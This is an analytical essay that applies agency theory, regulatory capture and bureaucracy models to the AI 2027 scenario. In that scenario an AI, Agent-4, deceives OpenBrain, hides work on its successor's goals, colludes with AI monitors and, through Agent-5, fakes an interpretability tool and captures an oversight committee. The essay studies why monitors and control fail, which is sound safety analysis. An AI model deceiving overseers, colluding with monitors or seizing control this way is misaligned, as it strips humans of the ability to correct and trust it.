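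Hanson also listed conditions that make agency problems worse, including more hidden information and action, noisier results, agents who are more nearly unique, and agents who can coordinate more easily. Agent-4 meets most of these conditions. It reasons in neuralese, no other model at OpenBrain can replace it, and its copies share memories. One could therefore accept all the literature Hanson cites and still expect Agent-4 to be an unusually bad case of an ordinary agency problem.

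Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, replied with examples of real child monarchs in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019). Richard III, the protector of Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. The chief administrator of Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, deposed him after 36 days. Armstrong argued that economists study agents who work under strong institutions that punish egregious behaviour. Without those institutions, he argued, agents betray their principals completely "when they can get away with it", and most of the economic literature becomes irrelevant. A commenter objected that a few deposed children are a biased sample, and that the useful comparison is whether child rulers were deposed more often than adult ones. That is a fair criticism of the examples, but it doesn't affect Armstrong's point about institutions.

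The economists' own texts support him on this. Jensen and Meckling note that the state uses its police powers to enforce contracts and that courts settle disputes. In the mine example, the owner's loss stops at 90 because the miner can only collect a bonus. The model leaves out theft, so it does not show that the miner would never steal the mine. No court could make Agent-4 honour an agreement, so OpenBrain has to rely on its own power and willingness to retrain, restrict or switch off Agent-4. In the race ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4 despite having evidence against it.

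The models also rarely cover an agent who is cleverer than its principal. When economists let one side make mistakes, they usually study a firm that exploits a customer or employee, so the cleverer side writes the contract. They also rarely consider a principal who doesn't know that some harmful action is possible. Even when they do, they may not learn much, because the harm follows almost directly from the assumption. An owner who has never heard of faking will offer 90 and end up with 910, but only because the example includes faking. Results in this field can also change a lot when the set-up changes slightly, so modest rents in existing models are weak evidence about Agent-4.

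Hanson rejects this kind of criticism. He says it would count equally against any theory in any field, since every theory makes assumptions that critics can question. He also argues that real principals are often unaware of what their agents might do, and that the literature exists to explain real cases. He adds that some models combine a principal of limited rationality with a perfectly rational agent without showing huge additional rents.

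Insisting on the burden of argument is reasonable when someone makes a surprising claim about a familiar situation, but it helps less when existing models have hardly covered the situation. The models with limited principals are still some evidence, and anyone who expects disaster from a gap in intelligence alone should explain why those models give such mild results. But the models presumably assume enforceable contracts and a short list of possible actions, and Armstrong and others dispute those assumptions.

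Modest rents could also be more dangerous than they look. Agent-4's rent is the freedom it gains from poor monitoring, including some latitude in how it designs Agent-5. Agency theory can be used to estimate the size of that gain, but it is little help in predicting what the agent will later do with it.

### Remedies for an agent that has no use for pay

Rauba and colleagues turn to economics mainly for remedies. Their January 2026 position paper concerns systems in which a person or a supervising AI splits a task among several AI agents and combines the results. They say the supervisor cannot see everything, because each agent works from its own limited context, nobody can read its intentions from its weights, and it may reveal only part of its reasoning or none. If an agent's goals also conflict with the supervisor's, they argue, scheming is "a rational response to imperfect monitoring".

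Rauba and colleagues treat an AI that secretly misbehaves now as a case of hidden action, and one that behaves well until it has gained enough trust as a case of hidden information about its type. The second comparison is looser, because hidden information normally concerns what the agent knows before signing a contract, and they admit that it is unclear what would count as a contract with an AI. They suggest that public deployment might. In AI 2027 that would be too late, since Agent-4 does its damage inside the company.

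An agent's payoff can be written as *v*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ(*x*, θᵢ) + *m*ᵢ, where *x* is the outcome, θᵢ is the agent's private type and *m*ᵢ is a payment. The principal can change the payments or restrict the possible outcomes. If the agent has no use for pay, *m*ᵢ drops out and the principal can only restrict the outcomes.

OpenBrain might be able to reward Agent-4 with something other than money, but giving it chips or autonomy would hand over the power OpenBrain is trying to keep. Threatening a single copy achieves nothing, because it does not mind being shut down, and threatening the whole collective also gives it a reason to hide the evidence.

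| Remedy | Why it works on people | What is left if the agent has no use for pay |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus | They want the money | Training scores, which still shape behaviour but can reward faking |
| Screening by a choice of contracts | Honest and dishonest people prefer different terms | Very little, since a schemer can choose whatever an honest model would choose |
| Audits with penalties | Fines and dismissal hurt | Detection, after which the owner has to retrain or restrict the model |
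| Reputation | Future work is worth more than cheating today | A reason for the collective to behave well until it has enough trust |
| Tournaments | They compete for a prize | A comparison of results, if the copies don't coordinate |
| Limits on what the agent can do | Limits remove the opportunity | The whole remedy, for as long as the limits hold |

Audits lose more of their effectiveness with AI copies than the table suggests. Holmström points out that if checks are precise and the penalty is high enough, the principal rarely has to make them, because even a small risk of severe punishment keeps the agent honest. This is why tax authorities can manage with so few inspectors. A copy that loses nothing by getting caught will not be deterred, so audits have to catch the harmful act itself in time to stop it, which requires far more checking.

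A tournament between copies will not reveal a fault they all share. Comparing workers helps an employer separate effort from luck because bad luck that affects everyone shows up in everyone's results, but a shared fault would show up in the same way and be mistaken for bad luck. Holmström also warns that comparing people who work together can damage cooperation or lead to collusion, and copies with shared memories could collude more easily than most colleagues.

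The remaining option is to limit what the agent can do. Human firms already do this. Most employees receive fixed pay, and firms control their work largely through job assignments and rules. Holmström and Milgrom argue that such constraints can replace incentives, and that they should be tightest where performance is hardest to measure. A salesperson on commission can be allowed some private business during working hours, because the commission still gives them a reason to sell, while a bureaucrat on a fixed wage should have less freedom. By this logic, OpenBrain should have restricted its models more as their work became harder to judge, but it gave them more independence instead. Limits also work only if someone notices when the agent gets around them, and OpenBrain leaves much of this monitoring to other AIs, which might side with the agent they are supposed to watch.

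## The political view: captured regulators and bureaucracies beyond their masters' control

In the scenario, older AI models, a small human safety team and, from October 2027, an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials are responsible for enforcing limits on Agent-4. In the race ending, they all fail. AI 2027 describes Agent-4's strategy as "capture", but political scientists and economists distinguish two ways of losing control over a subordinate body. Capture means the body has won over its overseer, who could still stop it but no longer tries. Bureaucratic autonomy means the overseer still wants to be in charge but knows too little, and so approves whatever the body's experts propose.

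These problems call for different remedies. A captured overseer needs to be replaced or given a better reason to do the job. An honest overseer who can't follow the work needs information, because an equally ignorant replacement would do no better.

### How an industry wins over its regulator

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture in a 1971 article, *The Theory of Economic Regulation*. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article never used the phrase "regulatory capture". Economists had often explained regulation as a way to correct market failures for the public's benefit. Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires the regulation it has, and that the rules work mainly in its favour. The state can give firms money, for instance, or keep out their competitors. One of his examples was the US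 Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

Industries tend to win these contests because they are better organised. Suppose a rule costs ten million consumers $5 each and earns five firms $8 million each. Consumers lose $50 million and the firms gain only $40 million, but each firm has good reason to hire lobbyists, while hardly any consumer would spend an afternoon fighting the rule to save $5. Stigler took this reasoning from the economist Mancur Olson. ProMarket (2021) lists lobbying, campaign finance and jobs for politicians after they leave office among the means an organised group can use.

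Stigler put his conclusion too strongly. Another ProMarket article, written for the fiftieth anniversary of his article, lists overclaiming as the first of its five core weaknesses. The prime example it gives is his most famous line, "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". Regulators can be captured, but one has to show that it happened in each case.

The case in AI 2027 that best fits Stigler involves no scheming AI. In February 2027, the President considers nationalising OpenBrain but defers to advisers who are technology industry leaders and who warn against killing the goose that lays the golden eggs. In July, OpenBrain's American competitors demand rules to slow it down, much as Stigler would have expected of losing firms, but OpenBrain already has the President's support. By the time Agent-4 arrives, the government is in the habit of leaving the company alone, and Agent-4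 benefits from that habit without having done anything to cause it.

### How experts come to rule

The German sociologist Max Weber thought a ruler could lose control of an administration without any bribery or lobbying. In *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, he compared a political master facing trained officials to a dilettante facing experts. One of his examples was Frederick the Great, the eighteenth-century king of Prussia. According to Weber, officials ignored Frederick's angry decrees against serfdom because they saw them as the passing ideas of an amateur.

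Weber also observed that a bureaucracy will usually work for anyone who gains control of it, and that officials often stay at their desks under an occupying army. This describes Agent-3 quite well, since it does its job without thinking much about whom the job serves. Agent-4 differs because it has a definite plan for the organisation's future.

In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), the economist William Niskanen assumed that bureaucrats want the largest possible budget. In his theory, a bureau knows what its work costs, but the legislature that pays for it does not. The bureau also makes a single offer, which the legislature can accept or reject.

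Suppose that *Q* projects a year are worth 100*Q* − *Q*²/2 to the legislature and cost 60 each. The legislature would do best with 40 projects, which are worth 3,200 and cost 2,400, a net gain of 800. The bureau instead offers 80 projects for 4,800, which is exactly what they are worth, so the legislature has no reason to refuse. The bureau's budget is then twice what it would be with 40 projects, and the legislature's net gain is zero.

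This result depends heavily on the legislature receiving a single offer. It would do much better if it could ask for a price on 40 projects or get a quotation from another bureau. OpenBrain has hardly anyone to ask besides the copies. From June 2027, Agent-3 suggests how the company should allocate its resources, and managers who first doubted its advice gradually come to rely on it as its short-term decisions turn out well. If only the copies know how many chips a line of research needs, they can ask for too many. The scenario doesn't show Agent-3 doing this. Agent-4's training rewards it for using computing power economically, but a bureau can be economical and still seek a larger share for its own purposes.

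A subordinate with a secret programme is better described as a shadow bureaucracy, a body inside an organisation that follows its own agenda behind the official chain of command. Neither Weber nor Niskanen quite describes this. Agent-4's work on its successor is a clear example. OpenBrain orders it to research how to give Agent-5 the right goals, and most of what Agent-4 needs to learn is the same whether those goals come from the Spec or from Agent-4. The AI Futures Project says in a footnote that most of this work therefore "happens in plain sight". Agent-4 only has to hide the rest, by making it hard to follow and perhaps by hacking some of the servers. Unlike Frederick's officials, who left his decrees undone, Agent-4 does nearly everything OpenBrain asks, changing only whom Agent-5 will serve.

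### What it costs to keep a supervisor honest

An owner who can't watch a worker may hire a supervisor to do it, but the worker can then pay the supervisor to keep quiet. The economist Jean Tirole analysed this problem in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985). He treated the organisation as a chain of a principal, a supervisor and an agent, and argued that coalitions between them can greatly reduce both supervision and communication.

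In Tirole's model, the agent's output depends on effort and on conditions that affect how productive the work is. The principal sees only the output, so when conditions are good, the agent can reach a modest target with little effort and pretend that they were bad. The supervisor sometimes finds hard evidence of the true conditions, which the supervisor can hide but cannot forge. The supervisor and the agent can make a secret deal before the supervisor reports.

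Suppose hiding the evidence is worth 100 to the agent, who will therefore pay the supervisor up to 100 to stay silent. If half of any bribe is lost because the two have to disguise it, the supervisor receives at most 50, so the principal must pay the supervisor more than 50 for the evidence. In general, if hiding the evidence is worth *S* to the agent and a share *k* of the bribe reaches the supervisor, the reward must exceed *kS*. With a sufficient reward, the supervisor reports and nobody pays a bribe, but the principal still has to pay more than the supervisor could have received in bribes.

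Under the formula, lowering *k* or *S* also reduces the reward needed. Rotating inspectors or forbidding gifts makes secret deals harder, which lowers *k*. If only a fifth of a bribe reaches the inspector, a reward of just over 20 is enough. The principal can lower *S* by leaving the agent less to gain from secrecy, for example with weaker rewards for output, though that usually means accepting less output.

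OpenBrain would have trouble meeting the assumption of hard evidence. Its warning signs about Agent-4 are a test in which adding noise improves the model's alignment work, and probes that activate when the model seems to be thinking about deception. The probes give false positives. Training Agent-3 to raise as many alarms as possible would produce more alarms, many of them wrong, and the human staff already ignore many warnings. Rewarding only correct alarms would be better, but someone would have to find out which ones are correct.

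The remedy fails altogether if the supervisor and the agent share aims. In the race ending, Agent-4 monitors Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. If keeping Agent-5's secret is already worth 100 to Agent-4, Agent-5 doesn't need to pay a bribe, so no value is lost in the transfer. OpenBrain would have to offer Agent-4 something it values at more than 100, and OpenBrain has nothing like that it could safely give. The two models could still collude under constant surveillance, because they don't need to make a deal.

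People can also collude by trading favours, which is a risk whenever supervisors and agents report on each other. For example, a manager and an employee who review each other can both be generous. During Agent-4's training, its copies help to grade one another. A copy that grades in one exercise may be graded in the next, so even copies that cared only about their own scores would gain from general leniency. Copies that care about the collective would not need this incentive to be lenient.

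The practical lesson is to choose a supervisor whose aims differ from the agent's, rather than to reward a friendly one. Agent-3 meets this condition because it has no loyalty to Agent-4, and it reports the warning signs. But it understands too little of what it sees to explain those signs, and rewarding it would not change that.

### The right to decide and control over decisions

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Principals can hold formal authority without real authority. They observe that shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate it, and these executives often approve whatever their divisions propose.

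Their model has several possible projects that all look alike at first. One is best for the principal and worth *B*, and one is best for the agent. Both make an effort to learn what the projects are worth; the principal succeeds with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*. If the principal succeeds, it chooses the best project. Otherwise it accepts the agent's recommendation, because choosing blindly could be worse. If neither succeeds, no project goes ahead.

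Suppose that OpenBrain's humans know enough to judge 5% of the decisions on their own, and that the AI knows enough in 90%.

| Who knows enough | Share of decisions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The humans | 5% | The humans choose |
| Only the AI | 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5% | The humans accept the AI's proposal |
| Nobody | 0.95 × 0.1 = 9.5% | Nothing goes ahead |

The humans have formal authority over every decision, and the AI has real authority over 85.5% of them.

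This arrangement can be sensible for the humans. Let α be the average share of *B* that they get when the AI's favourite project goes ahead. Leaving aside the effort of learning, their payoff is *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*. If *B* is 100 and α is 0.8, that comes to 5 + 68.4 = 73.4, whereas they would get 5 if they rejected every proposal they couldn't judge. An uninformed principal does better to accept whenever α is positive. Even if α were only 0.2, the humans would get 22.1 by accepting.

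But in this model the principal knows α, whereas OpenBrain only has a belief about it. Suppose the humans think that a well-meaning AI's proposals are worth 80 to them on average, but that there is a 5% chance the AI is hostile and its proposal will cause them a loss of *D*. They should accept only if 0.95 × 80 is more than 0.05 × *D*, so *D* must be below 1,520, which is nineteen times the usual gain. Losing control of the company for good is presumably far worse than that, so the committee in the race ending must either think the risk is tiny or leave it out of its calculation.

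A principal also has less reason to check as the agent improves. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the benefit of a little more information is proportional to (1 − α*e*)*B*. With α at 0.8 and *B* at 100, this is 76 when the AI knows enough in 30% of cases, and 28 when it knows enough in 90%. So the humans will check less just when the AI is gaining most in ability, and even less if the AI can persuade them that α is higher than it is.

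#### Why the boss stops checking

Aghion and Tirole identify several conditions that shift real authority to subordinates. OpenBrain has most of them.

Overload is the most obvious. A boss with too many subordinates can't learn much about what any of them is doing. OpenBrain has about ten alignment researchers with access to Agent-4, and 300,000 copies of it, or 30,000 copies per researcher. Aghion and Tirole find that some overload is good for a firm, because an overloaded boss can't interfere, and employees who don't expect to be overruled look harder for good projects. AI copies probably need much less encouragement to take initiative, because training gives them a drive to solve whatever problem is in front of them. OpenBrain therefore gets the disadvantages of overload with little of its usual benefit.

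Urgency has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole consider a boss who can delay a project to investigate it, while a competitor's product will make the project worthless after a time *T*. If one ignores interest, the boss should approve at once whenever α/(1 − α) is at least *hT*, where *h* is the initial rate at which an investigation succeeds. Suppose OpenBrain's investigators have roughly a 10% chance per week of finding out what Agent-4 is really proposing. If α is 0.8, OpenBrain should investigate only if it has more than 40 weeks before its competitor catches up, and DeepCent is about two months behind. If α were 0.4, the threshold would fall to just under seven weeks.

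The executives make a similar argument to the Oversight Committee. The formula counts the profit lost to a delay but assumes that the wrong project brings in nothing, whereas the safety team fears that it will be a disaster. The executives' argument also leaves out that possibility.

Authority can also pass to subordinates when several people share supervision of them. If all the supervisors benefit equally from good oversight, each may leave the work to the others. If they want different things, a clever subordinate can play them off against each other. The Oversight Committee has at least ten voting members, drawn from a company and a government that do not entirely trust each other. Agent-5 later also mediates between politicians, telling one official what a senator wants and suggesting how the two might cooperate.

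Aghion and Tirole show when a subordinate gains from sharing information that would help its boss investigate. Let β be the share of its own best payoff that the subordinate gets when the boss chooses, and let *e* be the probability that the subordinate knows enough to choose for itself. The subordinate gains from sharing only if β is greater than *e*. An AI that knows enough in 90% of cases would therefore rather keep the humans ignorant, unless their choices would give it more than 90% of what it could get by choosing for itself. A less capable AI would be more willing to explain itself, since it would gain more from a boss who knew what to do. When the humans ask Agent-4 about its research, it tells them that the work is too complicated and gives needlessly confusing explanations, as a junior expert with a project to protect might.

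Aghion and Tirole note that if one of the possible projects would do real harm, an uninformed principal can refuse to approve any proposal until the agent proves that it is not the harmful one. This resembles a safety case, in which a developer has to show that a system is safe before using it. The approach works only if the principal can verify the proof. Agent-5 builds OpenBrain a fake interpretability tool that gives accurate results in every test and then falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. The committee is therefore relying on Agent-5's word when it appears to have hard evidence.

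### OpenBrain's chain of overseers

OpenBrain uses each model to help supervise the next, with humans at the top. This arrangement is weak even in April 2027, when Agent-2 helps supervise Agent-3, because humans need several days to check what Agent-3 does in a day.

| Overseer | Overseen | What goes wrong | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-3 | Agent-4 | It reports warning signs but cannot understand Agent-4's reasoning | Lack of expertise |
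| Agent-4 | Agent-5 | It is on Agent-5's side | Shared aims |
| Agent-2 | Agent-5 | It does most of the monitoring and is far less capable | Lack of expertise |
| Oversight Committee | All the models | It sees evidence that Agent-5 has arranged, and likes what Agent-5 offers | Lack of expertise, then capture |

Agent-3 reviews every line of code that Agent-4 writes. Checking the thinking behind the code would take much more computing power. The AI Futures Project calculates that if OpenBrain spends 1% of its computing power on monitoring, and the monitor needs a tenth as much computing power to run as Agent-4, it can check one in ten of Agent-4's processing steps. Even then, Agent-4's neuralese is as incomprehensible to Agent-3 as Agent-3's is to humans.

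Most of the work of overseeing Agent-5 falls to Agent-2, the weakest overseer. Agent-3 and Agent-4 are slower and more expensive to run than Agent-5, and managers find it hard to justify paying more for a less intelligent model. OpenBrain could try to make Agent-3 cheaper with the methods that produced Agent-5, but Agent-3 doesn't understand them well enough to apply them. Agent-4 and Agent-5 do, but OpenBrain would then be relying on the models under suspicion to rebuild their own overseer, and Agent-5 has already designed much of the monitoring system.

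The humans can still read all of the code. Agent-5 could show them a false version but decides that the risk of discovery is too high, and it has little need to, since they can't understand the real one. Weber's dilettante similarly has full access to files he can't understand.

The committee's October vote comes at an earlier and more honest stage, when Agent-5 does not yet exist and the evidence has been gathered by Agent-3 and the human researchers. That evidence is suggestive but inconclusive, and six of the ten votes favour continuing to use Agent-4. The members face a real competitor, hear two reasonable-sounding arguments, and choose the one that lets them carry on. Neither bribery nor superhuman persuasion explains their choice. The company then makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but leave the problem in place.

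Full capture comes in November. Agent-5 promises profitable products, help with weapons research, smoother dealings with the bureaucracy and a decisive victory over China, the sorts of benefits that Stigler's firms offer politicians. The members have also already decided that things were probably fine, and reopening the question could damage their reputations because they would have to admit that they might have made a terrible mistake. By now they neither know how to stop Agent-5 nor want to.

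The AI Futures Project argues that its story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. That is plausible for the committee, because companies with less to offer have won over better-informed officials. It is less plausible for the rest of the story, because the deception underlying Agent-5's political success requires technical abilities that no human organisation has had. No ordinary lobbyist could build an interpretability tool that passes every test and still gives the wrong answer about one model.

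### The East India Company

The English East India Company is probably the best-known example of a body that outgrew its masters' control. Queen Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 to trade with Asia. Its shareholders elected directors in London, who sent orders to employees in India. An exchange of letters often took a year or more, so the employees had to make important decisions alone, and the directors learned of many of them too late to object.

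In 1757 one of these employees, Robert Clive, defeated the ruler of Bengal at the Battle of Plassey and helped put another in his place. The new ruler gave Clive a personal present of about £234,000. By 1765 the Company had the right to collect Bengal's taxes. The directors had wanted profitable trade and had not planned to take over a country, but they kept the revenue. They tried to ban large presents, but in 1765, shortly after the ban reached Calcutta, senior officials there accepted a fortune from another new ruler.

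The Company's relationship with Parliament looked more like capture, because its influence came from money rather than from the distance and local knowledge that let its employees in Bengal escape their directors' control. From 1767 the Company paid the British government £400,000 a year, which gave ministers a direct interest in its conquests. Men who had made fortunes in India also came home and bought seats in Parliament.

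Parliament took a long time to reassert itself. It passed a Regulating Act in 1773, after the Company ran short of cash and needed a £1.4 million loan. In 1784 it set up a Board of Control and declared schemes of conquest in India contrary to the nation's honour and policy. Richard Wellesley, who became governor-general in 1798, conquered large parts of India anyway. The directors complained about the expense and London recalled him in 1805, but Britain kept most of the territory. The Crown took over the government of India only in 1858, after a great rebellion.

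The case resembles OpenBrain most closely in its communication delay. A committee that takes a week to answer a question leaves Agent-4 on its own for the equivalent of a year at its speed, about as long as Calcutta often waited for London. In both cases the masters also benefit from what their subordinates do without permission, which makes those actions harder to undo. Wellesley could disobey a statute partly because he could expect his superiors to keep the results.

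The comparison fails on unity, because Company officials quarrelled constantly and mostly wanted to get rich, often at the Company's expense. Philip Francis, who sat on the governing council in Calcutta, fought a duel with the governor-general, Warren Hastings, in 1780. Francis went home and helped the politician Edmund Burke prepare Hastings's impeachment. Parliament learned a good deal about India from feuds like this one. If Agent-4's copies really share one set of aims, none of them will help build a case against another, as Francis did against Hastings, and OpenBrain will lack one of the sources of information that helped Parliament most.

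Britain also had a hold over these men that OpenBrain does not have over Agent-4. They planned to retire to England, where courts could try them and neighbours could snub them. The Company needed Parliament to renew its charter, usually every twenty years, and it depended on the Royal Navy. Even with these advantages, Parliament took 85 years to move from its first serious act of regulation to full control. London's control also did not mean good government for Indians, who had no vote in any of these bodies, so masters can control a subordinate without that control serving everyone else.

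### Budgets, appointments and complaints

Extreme cases like the East India Company can make bureaucracies seem harder to control than they usually are. In the 1980s, several American political scientists argued that Congress had much more power over federal agencies than people thought.

Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz made part of this argument in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). Critics had complained that Congress rarely inspected what agencies were doing. McCubbins and Schwartz called such inspections "police patrols" and contrasted them with "fire alarms", which are rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups challenge an agency's decisions and bring complaints to Congress. They argued that legislators sensibly prefer fire alarms, because patrols use up time on many actions that have harmed nobody, while alarms direct attention to decisions that somebody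 objects to.

In the late 1970s, members of Congress attacked the Federal Trade Commission as a runaway agency. In *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (1983), Barry Weingast and Mark Moran argued that the commission's activism had matched what the responsible Senate subcommittee wanted, until many of the members who supported it left and their successors wanted something else. An agency knows that Congress controls its budget and has a say in who runs it, so it usually adapts without being punished. Few hearings and sanctions might therefore mean that control is working very well or, equally, that nobody is paying attention. The political scientist Terry Moe later objected that Weingast and Moran had shown less congressional control than they thought, and had paid too little attention to the president and the agency's own leaders.

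OpenBrain has a version of each of these levers in the autumn of 2027. Its budget lever is computing power, since the copies can't run without chips. It can cut Agent-4's allocation at any time, but every cut slows research while DeepCent is close behind. Congress could cut the Federal Trade Commission's budget with much less harm to itself.

OpenBrain also decides which model to employ, and its safety team proposes bringing back Agent-3 to design a more transparent successor. But a president who dismisses an official can usually choose among candidates with independent careers, while OpenBrain's next candidate is a model that Agent-4 is building. Human appointments are also difficult. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive with someone it trusts, but gives up after the employees protest.

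Fire alarms work surprisingly well in the scenario, at least once. Agent-3's reports lead to an internal memo, which a whistleblower gives to the *New York Times*, and the uproar leads to congressional subpoenas and the creation of the Oversight Committee. OpenBrain had spent months disabling such alarms. In May, it sidelined or fired employees who sympathised with AI safety, for fear that they would talk to outsiders. It had also promised to share models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, then decided that "deployment" meant only release outside the company.

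This kind of alarm still requires somebody to notice the harm. A company hurt by a bad federal rule knows it is losing money. Nobody outside OpenBrain suffers when Agent-4 quietly spoils alignment research, and over the following months Agent-5 gives people cures, profits and good advice. The public has many complaints about AI, mainly about jobs, but these would not lead anyone to discover Agent-5's hidden aims. Patrols would be more useful here, but they require the expertise that OpenBrain lacks.

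Weingast and Moran's point about adaptation also applies to Agent-4, since the threat of retraining keeps it working on most of the tasks OpenBrain sets. To that extent, the humans are in control. They could test this by changing their instructions and checking whether Agent-4's work changed, much as the commission's work changed with the subcommittee. Agent-4 would pass this test on everything they can observe, but it would still choose Agent-5's loyalties, which they can't observe.

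The government also has an emergency plan, but it is designed for an AI that tries to escape. In August, officials worry that a rogue AI might get out and ally itself with a foreign power. The AI Futures Project compares this fear to the case of Hernán Cortés, who escaped the Aztec capital and returned with local allies to destroy it. The officials agree on a system for shutting down any data centre where something suspicious happens. This would be useful against an escape attempt, but if a model stays where it is and helps to decide what counts as suspicious, the system depends on the same overseers as the other safeguards.

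These levers weaken quickly once Agent-5 is in use. It starts advising senior officials in December 2027, and within a few months losing it would disable them as much as losing their laptop and their best friend at once. By mid-2028, it controls all of OpenBrain's computing power, and the humans' right to approve its major decisions is almost purely formal. But in October 2027 the committee can still use every lever. The slowdown ending starts with the same committee and the same evidence, but two members vote differently.

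## The view that a company of copies would be stronger than any human company

The East India Company's employees worked months of travel away from their directors and wanted to make their own fortunes. Most companies have milder versions of both problems, so they achieve less than the same number of people could if they all knew and wanted the same things. Copies of one AI model might come much closer to sharing the same knowledge and goals. If so, comparing Agent-4 with a corporation makes it look weaker than it is.

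### Why human companies stop growing

Markets coordinate much production with nobody in charge, so it is not obvious why firms exist. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, argued that they exist because using a market has costs, such as finding out prices and negotiating a contract for every job. An employer replaces many of these contracts with one, under which a worker agrees to follow orders within certain limits.

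Coase then asked why one big firm doesn't produce everything. He thought organising becomes more expensive as a firm grows, and the person in charge makes more mistakes about where people and materials are most useful. A firm stops growing when handling one more transaction itself would cost as much as leaving it to the market or to another firm. Better management lets firms grow larger, as did the telephone and the telegraph. But Coase added in a footnote that the telephone could also shrink firms if it reduced the cost of using the market more than the cost of management. AI could shrink firms in the same way, since copies that can run a huge company cheaply can presumably also find suppliers and draft contracts cheaply.

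Organising people is expensive partly because someone has to watch them. In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz gave the example of two men lifting cargo into a truck. Nobody can tell from the loaded truck how hard each man lifted, so each is tempted to let the other do the work. They can hire a monitor, but he might slack off too unless he keeps whatever is left after everyone else has been paid.

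Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, added control loss. He defined control as the share of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. Each level cannot restore what the level before it lost, so the losses multiply. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, describe the experiments that Williamson relied on, in which the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people pass stories and drawings along a chain. After eighteen people had each redrawn the previous person's sketch, an owl had turned into a recognisable cat.

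Control loss occurs even when subordinates want exactly what their superiors want, because messages still get garbled and the leader of a larger organisation has to know each part in less detail. Shared aims would therefore not be enough to make a huge company of copies work well.

Suppose 300,000 copies do the work and each manager directs ten subordinates. The copies need 30,000 managers, who need 3,000 managers of their own, and so on through 300, 30 and 3 to a single leader. The leader's orders pass through six layers. If each layer preserves 90% of the leader's intention, about 53% of it (0.9⁶) reaches the bottom. If each layer preserves 99%, about 94% does.

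This difference can determine whether a large firm is worth running. In Williamson's model, each worker costs about the same however large the firm is, but contributes less as the chain of command gets longer. Suppose a perfectly directed worker brings in 2 after the cost of materials and is paid 1, and managers at each level are paid one and a half times as much as the people directly below them. Including a share of the managers' pay, each worker costs about 1.18. If each layer keeps 90%, the firm does best with 10,000 workers, making a profit of about 1,360. With 100,000 workers its profit is only about 450, and with a million it loses nearly 114,000. If each layer keeps 99%, a firm with a million workers makes over 700,000 and would make more by growing further.

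Canbäck (2002), in *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, observed that no American business had more than a million employees or more than ten levels of hierarchy. Walmart and Amazon now each employ more than a million people, so the Agent-4 collective's headcount is fairly ordinary. It would be new, though, for a workforce of that size to pass instructions from the leader to the lowest level with almost nothing lost.

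### Copying the manager

Robin Hanson, who expected the costs of delegating to AI to stay modest, had already imagined an economy of copied workers in *The Age of Em* (2016). The workers are "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains. An em can plan a job and train for it, then split into many copies that carry it out. The firm pays for the training once, and every copy remembers making the plan. Firms usually copy whole teams. In the *Introduction*, Hanson concludes that em firms would be larger and better coordinated than ours, partly because bosses would run faster than their staff.

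A manager that thinks faster than its staff can supervise more of them, which shortens the chain of command. If it thinks ten times as fast, it can give each of 100 subordinates as much attention as an ordinary manager gives each of ten.

| Subordinates per manager | Layers for 300,000 workers | Intention reaching the bottom if each layer keeps 90% | If each layer keeps 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 53% | 94% |
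| 100 | 3 | 73% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 81% | 98% |

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) goes further. Patel imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The copies would set each product's strategy, review every code change and handle all negotiations. Patel developed the essay with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, and was only 25% sure that it roughly describes how such firms would work.

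Copying the chief executive could reduce control loss a good deal. Even when a chief executive sends every employee the same email, a broad order leaves most of the details open, and each manager fills them in differently. A copy of the chief executive would probably fill them in much as the original would have.

A company of copies could also reproduce its best parts. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asked why exceptional companies don't clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen answered that companies are made of people, and nobody can copy people. If one of Agent-4's research groups worked unusually well, OpenBrain could copy the whole group the same afternoon, including its skills and working habits, if it had enough chips.

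The copied managers would not stay identical for long. After a week at Agent-4's speed, two managers that started out the same would each have a year of separate experience. OpenBrain could restart both from a common version, but it would lose what they had learned. To stay alike without forgetting, the managers would need a way to share their experience.

### Sharing what the copies learn

Patel expects a central AI to send out specialised copies and then absorb what they learn. It might read their written summaries, take in their internal vectors, or have its own weights edited to include a particular insight.

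*AI 2027* describes a more gradual method, called iterated distillation and amplification. In the amplification step, OpenBrain uses far more computing power than usual on a task, for example by running many copies in parallel, and keeps the best results. In the distillation step, it trains a new model to reach the same results quickly. It then repeats both steps with the new model. If a thousand copies attempt a problem and three of them solve it, later copies may all be able to solve problems of that kind. Training at a human company can't give every employee the skills of its three best engineers.

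Copies might also communicate better than people do. A neuralese vector of 5,000 16-bit numbers can hold 80,000 bits, as much as about 4,800 tokens at AI 2027's figure of 16.6 bits per token. AI 2027's comparison is about a model passing its thoughts back to itself, but Patel expects copies to send such vectors to one another, with "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". Because copies of one model share weights, a vector should mean much the same to all of them. Different models, such as Agent-3 and Agent-4, lack this advantage.

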